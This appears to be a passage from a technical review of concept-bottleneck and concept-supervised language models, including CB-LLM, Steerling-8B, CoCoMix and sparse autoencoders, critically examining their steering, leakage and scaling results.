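Adversarial training barely changed detection but greatly improved steerability. On DBpedia, the model trained without it recognised the category 99.3% of the time, but changing the concept activation produced the wanted category only 21% of the time. This is the same problem as with the finance probe in the first section, here in a working language model. The researchers call the lower scores close to random. That is fair for SST2, but 52% on AG News is about twice chance, and 21% on DBpedia is about three times chance.

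The claim that fluency does not suffer is too strong. Perplexity was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, and about twice as high on Yelp. Across Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, it was higher in ten of twelve comparisons. Sun and colleagues argue that small differences do not matter because perplexity can approach 500 when text is not fluent. This argument is reasonable for a perplexity of 18 against 12, but weaker for 79 against 31, the SST2 result for Llama 2 13B.

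### How far the steering scores can be trusted

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, reran the published Yelp model and obtained the same steerability score, 0.950. They also found that the RoBERTa classifier that produces this score tends to label garbled text positive. It gave a different steering method 0.916, although that method's text was badly degraded, with a perplexity of 432. A second classifier gave the same method 0.500, no better than chance. A high steerability score therefore needs an accompanying fluency check. The CB-LLM's perplexity on Yelp was 13, which suggests that its score is not a result of this bias.

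Bing and Shao built a related model that controls several attributes of a restaurant review, such as sentiment, cuisine and tense. Each attribute has its own block of numbers, from which a small classifier inside the model predicts the attribute. To steer the model, they searched for numbers that would make these classifiers output the wanted attributes. The search found such numbers, but the resulting text showed the attributes about as often as chance would predict, and much of it was repeated words. The chosen numbers lay three to seven times further from those used in training than numbers that did work. When Bing and Shao instead used a small network that predicts the average numbers for reviews with the wanted attributes, accuracy rose from about 42% to between 55% and 76%, depending on the model. So even when the text depends on the concept activations, satisfying the classifiers that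 read them does not ensure that the text will have the wanted attributes.

The CB-LLM sets an activation directly, so it does not run this search. But setting the activation to 100 may put it far above its normal range. If so, the test fails one of the conditions Madsen and colleagues set for interventions, that the model should stay in states like those it encountered in training.

### How much of the text the named concepts explain

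Sun and colleagues do not report how much the unlabelled layer contributes to each word choice, though they could calculate it, because the token scores are a sum of a concept part and an unlabelled part. With only four concepts for AG News, the unlabelled layer's contribution is probably large. The four activations should stay roughly constant within an article on one topic, so nearly everything that distinguishes one sentence from the next has to come from the unlabelled layer. The concepts can explain why a text is about sport, but not why it reports that a particular team won. Steerling-8B, by comparison, has over 33,000 concepts, supervised from the start of pretraining.

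The training objective does not reward using the concepts either. Adversarial training discourages topic information in u, but not reliance on u for everything else. The penalty R applies only to the weights from the concepts to the tokens, so it slightly discourages using the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes penalising reliance on the unlabelled channel directly.

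The separation may also be incomplete. The classifier used to detect the topic in u is linear and is trained alongside the layer it tests, so u might still contain the topic in a form the classifier can't detect. Training a new classifier on u after all other training has finished would be a proper held-out check. The rise in steerability is good but indirect evidence that the separation works to some extent.

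Unrelated information can also leak into the named concepts, because the concept layer trains jointly with the next-token loss, its activations can take any non-negative value, and no term in the objective keeps such information out of c. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes adding such a term to bottleneck models. The crowd workers judged only the classifier, so they could not have noticed any leakage in the language model. All the scores for generated text are automatic.

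### A chatbot with a switch for toxicity

The same design can control a chatbot's behaviour. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on conversations, some of them toxic, and gave it four named concepts. Two detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate on the test set, and replies matched the chosen setting 91.4% of the time.

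The detection figure probably overstates how well the chatbot would recognise harmful requests in practice, because people who want harmful answers often disguise their requests. Steering failed in roughly one intervention in twelve, which is a high failure rate for a safety measure. In the demonstrations, a person chooses the reply setting by hand, so recognising a harmful request does not itself make the reply benign. Anyone who can set these activations can also turn on toxic replies, which the chatbot can produce because its training included examples of them.

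## Steerling-8B: pretraining a language model on labelled concepts

Sun and colleagues built the text-generating version of CB-LLM by adding at most 14 named concepts to an already pretrained model. The company Guide Labs instead supervised more than 33,000 concepts from the start of pretraining. It announced the resulting model, which has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, in *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen and colleagues later described how the company built the model. They argue that shaping activations while they form is easier than reorganising them afterwards.

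Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, rather than always predicting the next token, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. The model learns to treat the marker that hides a token as missing information, and the researchers use this to estimate how much each word of a prompt affected the output. The concept supervision does not depend on this design, since they also tested it on ordinary next-token models.

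### Building the concept library

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so the company built an automatic labelling system called Atlas. It first split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. The tags for a passage about a cartoon fishing trip included "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing techniques".

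This produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The researchers turned the tags into vectors, grouped similar ones into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not belong together. The Mistral model then named and described each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicate clusters left about 33,600 concepts, such as "infant feeding nutrition" and "careers in sales and support". Three short fixed lists, for tone, demographic references and alignment, brought the total to 33,732.

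Finally, the researchers trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign these concepts to text, and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the pretraining data. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so it doesn't show where in the chunk the concept appears.

The Mistral model also graded the labels from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62, and the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50. The annotator's labels averaged 2.94 on chunks it had not trained on, slightly below the grade for "moderately present". Madsen and colleagues count a grade of 2 as a success, although the grading instructions describe it as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. Because the same model wrote the tags, its grades are not independent evidence. People who checked tags and concepts on 50 chunks graded them about 0.4 points higher, but they did not check the annotator's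 labels. None of these grades account for concepts that the annotator missed.

In *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, Monson (2026) released a public dataset of 10 billion tokens labelled by an improved version of the system. The dataset uses a different list of 16,790 concepts, so outsiders can inspect this kind of label but not the exact labels used to train Steerling-8B.

### What people made of the names

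A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest lift,

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which compares how often a word appears in chunks with the concept and in all chunks. A word found in 2% of the concept's chunks but only 0.1% of all chunks has a lift of 20.

Nine people saw these word lists for 100 concepts, without the names. They wrote their own names and rated how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. They found a clear concept in 55% of the 303 responses, a borderline one in 27%, and only noise in 17%. Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

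| Name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names are therefore at least as good as human ones at describing the word lists. The comparison somewhat favours Atlas, because the Mistral model received 50 to 100 tags from each cluster, while the participants received only the words. More importantly, nobody in this study compared the names with texts, so a concept with a good name may still be attached to the wrong chunks.

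### The exact split of each prediction

The concept module sits between the model's last layer and its output. It takes the final activation h and computes a probability k_i for each named concept. It does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and acquire whatever meaning training gives them. Their probabilities are u_j. Each concept also has a learned vector of the same length as h, written K_i for named concepts and U_j for unknown ones. The module computes

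k̂ = Σ k_i·K_i

û = Σ u_j·U_j

ε = h − k̂ − û

where ε is the residual, the part of h that the concepts do not reproduce. It follows that h = k̂ + û + ε. To score a possible token y, the model multiplies h by that token's output vector W_y, and the score splits the same way:

h·W_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first term is a sum in which named concept i contributes k_i·(K_i·W_y). In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

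In a small example, h is (2, 1), the output vector for "stocks" is (1, 1), and the one for "butter" is (−0.5, 1).

| Part | Vector | Score for "stocks" | Score for "butter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "investing", 0.9 × (1, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.45) | 1.35 | 0 |
| Named concept "cooking", 0.1 × (−1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Unknown concept, 0.5 × (1.6, 0.2) | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.90 | −0.30 |
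| Residual | (0.40, 0.35) | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3.00 | 0 |

If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "stocks" would be σ(3), or 0.95. Deleting the "investing" contribution while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the score to 1.65 and the probability to 0.84. Anyone can calculate that change from the table in advance, so the split meets Madsen and colleagues' first condition for interventions.

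However, the arithmetic makes this split exact whether or not the concepts are right. Suppose the module wrongly gives "investing" a probability of 0.2. The contribution of "investing" to "stocks" falls to 0.30, the residual's rises to 1.80, and the total is still 3.00. The residual always makes up the difference, so unless someone intervenes, a detection error in the concept module has no effect on the finished model's prediction. Random concept vectors would give an equally exact split. Steerling-8B does not have a bottleneck in the strict sense, because information can reach the output through the residual without passing through any concept.

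An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), closed this path by passing only k̂ + û to the output. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it lowered accuracy in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the sensible continuation of a passage and guessing gives 25%, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it.

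### What the losses reward

Since the split is exact for any set of vectors, the training losses have to give the concepts their meaning. The objective is

L = L_LM + λ_1·L_concept + λ_2·L_rec + λ_3·L_indep

L_LM is the loss for filling in hidden tokens, and the three weights were all 1 in pretraining. Training also randomly drops part of the residual, which penalises the model for relying on it too heavily. The researchers raised the dropout rate from 10% in pretraining to 30% in mid-training, a final stage of 150 billion tokens.

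The concept loss has to work with labels for whole chunks. If k_(c,t) is the probability of concept c at token t, the probability that it appears at least once in the chunk is

P_c = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_(c,t))

and L_concept compares P_c with the label. One token with a probability of 0.78 satisfies a positive label as well as 150 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, since 1 − 0.99^150 is also 0.78. The loss therefore does not require a concept to become active at the words that express it. It also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although some are only missing from the annotator's output.

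The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out:

L_rec = ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

Here k̂_true is what k̂ would be if the concept probabilities matched the labels exactly. This loss helps keep the residual small, but it does not reward the model for using named concepts. If every K_i were zero, the unknown concepts could still reproduce all of h, leaving no residual.

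The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating the named ones. It penalises the covariance between each coordinate of k̂ and each coordinate of û, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together. Covariance detects only linear relationships. For example, if x is equally often −1, 0 and 1, then x and x² have zero covariance, although x determines x². Madsen and colleagues respond that a linear measure is appropriate because the token scores are linear sums. Zero covariance does ensure that the two parts' contributions to a score are uncorrelated, but û can still contain information about the named concepts. The size of the loss is also hard to interpret, since halving û would cut it to a quarter without making the two parts any less correlated.

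### Feeding in true labels on a schedule

Leakage is also a risk here. Independent training would limit it, but that means training the model only on true concept values, which aren't available when the model is in use. The model would then have to rely on its own predictions without having been trained on them.

Madsen and colleagues compromise by randomly replacing k̂ with k̂_true, with a probability that starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining and reaches 0 by the end of mid-training. Using the true labels in place of the predicted ones is meant to stop the language-modelling loss from rewarding extra information in the predictions. They replace û, the unknown part, with h − k̂_true on a similar schedule.

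To check whether concepts keep their meaning, the researchers list the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most. The Mistral model then rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens match the concept's name. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this alignment score reached about 3.7 when the probability of using true labels stayed at 0.5, but about 2.6 when that probability fell to 0 early in training. Steerling-8B's score barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77, when the probability fell to 0 in mid-training.

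That is good evidence that the schedule helps, but it does not test for leakage. The alignment score measures the vector K_i, which is the same for every text, whereas leakage would appear in the probability k_i, which varies between texts. A direct test would try to predict unrelated properties of a text from its named concept probabilities, but Madsen and colleagues do not report one. By the end of mid-training, the concept loss is the main protection left, and a concept loss alone did not prevent leakage in the crow and raven example.

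### What the concept module costs

The researchers trained next-token and diffusion models, with and without the concept module, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. With the same amount of computation, the models with the module had a somewhat higher loss. Madsen and colleagues describe the gap as small and constant but do not give a single figure for it.

Their fitted curves suggest that the gap shrinks as computation increases. For next-token models, the lowest achievable loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.060) without concepts and C^(−0.070) with them, where C is the computation used. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. The researchers think the steeper curves are partly an artefact, because the concept module accounts for about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model but about 4% at the size of Steerling-8B.

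The results are good evidence that the disadvantage of training with concepts does not grow over the range of computing budgets tested, but that range is narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The largest budget was 17 times the smallest for models without concepts and 31 times for models with them. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more computation than the largest of these budgets, and the researchers did not train a version without concepts for comparison. They used the smaller models with concepts to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct token roughly 10% less probability than expected.

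They also compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training computation | Average of 7 tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
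| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Madsen and colleagues correctly say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models' average score, which is 57.8. Its lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K, where it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K before mid-training, which added a large amount of mathematical text. LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, and it scored ten points higher with about twice the computation. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

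### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that models become more interpretable as they grow. They base this on four measures, all of which improved with more computation in the smaller models. The table compares the forecast from the smaller diffusion models with the result for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | Better when | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
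|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The first two measures are training losses, calculated on new text. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that does not come from the residual. The reconstruction loss and the residual dropout both raise this share. Larger models with more training would be expected to do better on quantities that the training optimises. The improvement shows that the optimisation works at scale and carries over to new text, but it does not show whether people can understand the model better.

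The concept loss is hard to interpret without a baseline. The annotator assigned about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. If the reported loss is an average over all concepts, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, without reading the text, would score about 0.0023. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports on new text (50% is chance) is better evidence that Steerling-8B recognises concepts.

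Concept alignment is the most informative of the four because no loss in the scaling experiments targeted it directly. But it improved little beyond a fairly small model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter test model scored about 3.7, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 with roughly 200 times the computation. During Steerling-8B's own pretraining, the score peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third, when the model relied more on its own concept predictions and had to fill in more hidden tokens.

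The choice of measure also matters. Ismail and colleagues had measured concept detection by AUC instead of loss and found that it stayed flat across three model sizes, as did how narrowly each concept focused on particular words. The evidence is stronger for the claim that the concepts survive scaling than for the claim that models become easier to understand as they grow.

### How much the named concepts explain

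A concept contribution of 0.876 seems to say that concepts explain nearly 88% of each prediction, but the measure adds named and unknown concepts together:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the earlier example, it is 0.75 for both words. The named concepts alone account for 0.45 of the total for "stocks" and 0.25 for "butter".

Neither Madsen and colleagues nor the model's original announcement gives this division for Steerling-8B. According to the announcement, over 84% of the contribution comes from the concept module, and removing the residual has only a small effect on several tests. Both results could hold even if the unknown concepts supplied most of the concept module's contribution. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so outside researchers could calculate the division themselves.

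Several facts suggest that the named share is well below 88%. Most of the named concepts are topics, which, like those of CB-LLM, do little to explain the choice of individual words. The unknown concepts outnumber the named ones three to one, and the reconstruction loss trains them to supply everything the named ones leave out. In the paper's example of an answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the largest contribution is 0.017, from "Risk and Danger", and the top five add up to 0.05. The paper does not give the unit, but if these are shares of the total, even the most important concepts each explain very little.

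The measure also counts contributions that have no effect on the output. If û added 10 to the score of every token, the probabilities would stay the same, but the concept contribution would rise.

The unknown concepts are partly interpretable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens they promote most, and finds concepts for British spelling, spelled-out numbers and the word "you" in six languages. On a combined measure of coherence, most score between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled concepts, though a language model rated the two groups as about equally clear. Steerling-8B was meant to make this kind of interpretation after training unnecessary. For the unknown part of a prediction, its advantage over an ordinary model is that researchers have a fixed list of vectors to interpret.

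### Steering with a concept's own vector

In *simulus shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the user simulus objected that a loss on concept activations might make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Steering experiments test for such an effect more directly than the four measures do.

To promote a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector K_c to the hidden states of several layers, before the concept module. This is the ordinary steering method from the first section, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters, so it does not need to be estimated from examples. They tested 72 random concepts and had the Mistral model grade the text from 0 to 2, once for the presence of the concept and once for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either is low.

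| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Adding a concept's vector causes the model to write about that concept, but steering after pretraining was unreliable. Roughly a third of concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active in the concept module, however strongly the researchers added the vector. The researchers attribute this to the model never having encountered added vectors in training, which breaks their own rule that interventions should put a model in familiar states.

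They therefore trained the model on steering during mid-training, using 400 million tokens with concept labels for individual words. When they added a concept's vector, one loss trained the concept module to detect that concept, and another raised the probability of words with a high lift for it. Compared with otherwise identical training, this raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and hardly changed the scores on other tests.

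Even so, steering the final model scores 1.15, no better than the 1.16 from describing the concept in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues measured prompting only before mid-training. Mid-training improved the model in other ways, so prompting may now be further ahead. Steering is still useful where a prompt is impractical or where a user could override it.

Suppressing a concept takes more than deleting its term from the sum. Subtracting the contribution of a concept about academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin", as intended. But the concept's vector had also been lowering the scores of many words unrelated to publishing, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", so subtracting its contribution raised them. The researchers now subtract only the positive contributions.

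### The alignment-related concepts

Only 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment. Madsen and colleagues do not name them or report how accurately the model detects them, and no experiment in the paper steers with them specifically. The researchers supplied the alignment list, and a language model then chose which of its categories applied to each chunk. These labels describe the training text. A label for deception, for example, could mark stories about liars, and a model that detects it would not necessarily detect its own attempts to deceive a user.

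Guide Labs has published one safety experiment, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which does not mention the eight labels. The company gave the model prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm, suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers, and copied in the pattern of concept activations from the reply "I cannot help with that". The share of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, which the company says was a larger effect than it got from fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples.

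The experiment shows that changing concept activations can change safety-relevant behaviour without further training. A 29% failure rate is still high for a safety measure, especially one that supplies the activation pattern of a refusal. The company reports no results for harmless requests, so the method may make the model refuse those too. If it is meant only for harmful prompts, something else has to identify them first. The fine-tuning comparison also involves a different model, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from Steerling-8B's concepts.

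## CoCoMix: predicting concepts taken from another model

Madsen and colleagues had to label Steerling-8B's pretraining text with named concepts before training the model. Labels can also come from the activations of an existing language model. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained new models to predict concepts found in the activations of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their method, CoCoMix, doesn't need names for the concepts because a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds them automatically.

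### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more features than there are numbers in an activation. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

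z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

In the simplest version, f sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so apart from the constant b_dec, the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_j|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second drives most feature activations to zero. Tack and colleagues used a variant called TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations.

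Suppose each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, which for x = (1.6, 1.2) gives 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0. With K = 1, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder rebuilds x exactly as 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6). The first two features could also rebuild x exactly, as 1.6 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1). The activation does not determine which description is right, but training favours the third feature because it can rebuild x by itself.

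### Turning GPT-2's activations into labels

The GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Its SAE reads the activation at layer 6, which has 768 numbers, and keeps 32 of 32,768 features active. Many of these describe the text so far without affecting the next word, so Tack and colleagues score each feature by its influence on GPT-2's prediction:

a_j = c_j · ∂(−log p)/∂c_j

Here p is GPT-2's probability for the actual next token, and c_j is the feature's activation before the TopK step, so the score also covers features that TopK sets to zero. The derivative measures how the loss changes when c_j rises slightly. If c_j is 2 and the derivative is −0.3, the score is −0.6, so the feature lowers the loss by roughly 0.6.

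The four features with the highest scores become the labels for that token. Taken literally, this rule selects features that make the correct token less likely, since those that make it more likely have negative scores. The researchers describe the selected features as the most influential ones, so the published formula probably has a sign error.

The scores depend on the correct next token, so the labels contain some information about that token. The new model has to predict the labels from the preceding text alone.

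### Predicting the concepts and mixing them in

A linear head on the new model's fourth or sixth layer, depending on the model's size, scores each of the 32,768 concepts. The concept loss is the average of −log q over the four labels, where q is the probability the head gives to a label. It reaches its minimum of 1.39 when each label gets a probability of 0.25. The researchers multiply this loss by 0.1 and add it to the next-token loss.

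The concept predictor is a side head of the kind described in the first section. CoCoMix also keeps the 32 highest concept scores, converts them into a single vector ĉ, and inserts ĉ into the sequence after each token's own activation. The later layers receive h_1, ĉ_1, h_2, ĉ_2 and so on.

The ordinary activations still reach the output, so CoCoMix is not a bottleneck. The next-token loss also trains the concept scores through ĉ, so leakage is possible, as in jointly trained bottleneck models. Tack and colleagues do not test for leakage.

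### Fewer tokens but more computation

The researchers trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the main experiment, each model trained on 200 billion tokens. The largest CoCoMix model matched an ordinary model's perplexity on new text using about 43 billion (21.5%) fewer training tokens.

CoCoMix reduces the amount of text needed for training, but not the computation. The inserted vectors double the number of positions in 18 of the largest model's 24 layers. A rough count from the published dimensions suggests about 60% more computation per token than in the ordinary model. If so, CoCoMix needs nearly 30% more computation to reach the same perplexity, not counting the computation used to run GPT-2 to produce the labels. That could still be worthwhile when good text is scarcer than computing power.

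The extra computation does not seem to explain the whole gain. Tack and colleagues also trained a model with a "pause token" inserted at every position. This token is a learned vector with no concept information. CoCoMix did better than this model with slightly less computation. The comparison no longer appears in the abstract of the version published in 2026.

The paper also compares CoCoMix with knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns to match the probabilities an existing model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. The teacher was GPT-2, and each new model trained on 20 billion tokens. The table shows average perplexity on three collections of text (lower is better) and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

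| Size | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: distillation | Perplexity: CoCoMix | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: distillation | Accuracy: CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386M | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38B | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

CoCoMix has the best average at every size, but it hardly differs from distillation when the teacher is larger than the new model, as in the first row. Its advantage appears when the teacher is smaller. Distillation then trains the new model to imitate predictions worse than its own, whereas CoCoMix uses the teacher only to identify which concepts matter.

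The averages also depend heavily on single tests. Most of the 386M model's improvement in perplexity comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where perplexity fell from 26.3 to 19.3. Three-fifths of the 1.38B model's one-point gain in accuracy comes from WinoGrande, on which the ordinary model scored 50.0%, the score expected from random guessing.

### What prediction and mixing each contribute

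To separate the effects of concept prediction and mixing, Tack and colleagues trained 69M-parameter models with only one of the two. Concept prediction alone lowered perplexity modestly. Mixing alone, with no concept loss to give the inserted vector a meaning, had little effect. Using both lowered perplexity more than prediction alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from the labels, and mixing helps later layers use what the head has learned.

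Prediction alone also takes much less computation than prediction with mixing, since it doesn't lengthen the sequence and developers can remove the head after training. The researchers did not compare the two versions at equal computation, so mixing may not be worth the extra compute.

Other tests on the 69M model support the choice of labels. Selecting features by their influence instead of their activation improved token efficiency by 17.5%. Training the model to predict GPT-2's whole activation, without the SAE, made it worse, and the researchers suspect this is because the activation contains noise that the SAE filters out. Adding ĉ to the token's activation also helped, but less than inserting it as a separate vector.

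### Steering with borrowed concepts

The researchers steered the 386M model by multiplying one concept's score by a constant. When they amplified the concept they call "site address", the model completed the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the" with Ticketmaster.com. Amplifying the same concept in GPT-2 also produced a web address, which suggests that the new model had learned the concept from GPT-2 and that its output depends on that concept.

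Steering did not work in every example. With a different prompt, the "phone" concept produced a sentence about a relational database. The "aggressive tone" concept produced "I'm not sure what is going on here". The demonstrations show that steering can work, but they cover only six of the 32,768 concepts, and Tack and colleagues do not report how often it succeeds.

### Can people name the concepts?

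*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, described in ordinary language. CoCoMix needs such features to support its claim to interpretability, but not to improve next-token prediction, since a label can help with that even if no one can say what it means.

Researchers usually check this automatically. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, a language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it. The model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

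A high score does not show that the language model learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. SAEs from the trained and random models often had similar scores. Features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular tokens. A feature that responds only to "iPhone" is easy to name, but it is little evidence of what the model has learned.

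The list of concepts also depends on the autoencoder, so GPT-2's 32,768 features are one of many possible lists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs may learn narrower, combined concepts instead of only adding ones that smaller SAEs missed. The third feature in the two-number example is such a combination. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no setting that was clearly correct.

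Even when a correct list of features exists, an SAE may miss much of it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. A TopK SAE, the type CoCoMix uses, recovered 43% of them, and three other types recovered 7% to 9%. All four types missed mainly the rarer features. If GPT-2's SAE has the same weakness, CoCoMix's labels will represent common concepts better than rare ones.

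In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), the model being trained learns its own concept vocabulary from its activations, so it doesn't need another model's SAE. These concepts don't have names either.

### Sets of related words as targets

A training target can also be a list of words that anyone can read. In "this sticker can be placed here", the words "attached" and "put" would do almost as well as "placed", but ordinary training counts them as wrong. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, reward the model for predicting any word in such a set:

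L_concept = −log Σ p(t), summed over the words t in the set

If the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "attached" 0.15, "put" 0.10 and "positioned" 0.05, the ordinary loss for "placed" is −log 0.20, or 1.61. The concept loss is −log 0.50, or 0.69, because the four probabilities add up to 0.50. It depends only on this total, so the model can spread probability over the set but does not have to.

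An earlier method, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), grouped words such as "mom", "mommy" and "mother". Zhang and colleagues build sets for nouns, verbs and adjectives in context. They take the model's 100 most likely next tokens and either keep those whose vectors resemble the original word's or have an instruction-tuned version of the model choose. They fine-tuned nine Llama, Qwen and Falcon models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 2 million tokens each.

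This method supervises outputs, but it also changed the activations. The researchers averaged each sentence's last-layer activations into one vector and compared the similarity of these vectors with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. The vectors agreed with the ratings more than they did after ordinary fine-tuning. Random word sets of the same size produced less agreement, so the gain depends on the words being related. Giving nouns, verbs and adjectives more weight in the ordinary loss also produced less agreement.

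Accuracy improved on multiple-choice questions about science and facts but not on common-sense questions. Overall perplexity was about one to two points worse than after ordinary fine-tuning, although the models predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives better.

Supervising one word per text gave nearly the same agreement with human ratings as supervising all eligible words, and a quarter of the training texts was enough. The method may therefore be making the model's existing knowledge of word meanings easier to read from its activations rather than teaching it much that is new. Unlike CoCoMix, it also leaves no labelled activation that a person could inspect or adjust.

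### Training activations to suit an autoencoder

A model can also learn activations that an SAE can easily decompose, instead of predicting the SAE's features. The forum post *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* describes an experiment with a tiny four-layer language model that learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's works. The researchers trained SAEs alongside it at five points in the network and added the SAEs' losses to the model's own.

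The model can reduce the reconstruction error in this objective by shrinking every activation, without making the activations any easier to decompose. The researchers therefore scaled the error by the size of the activations.

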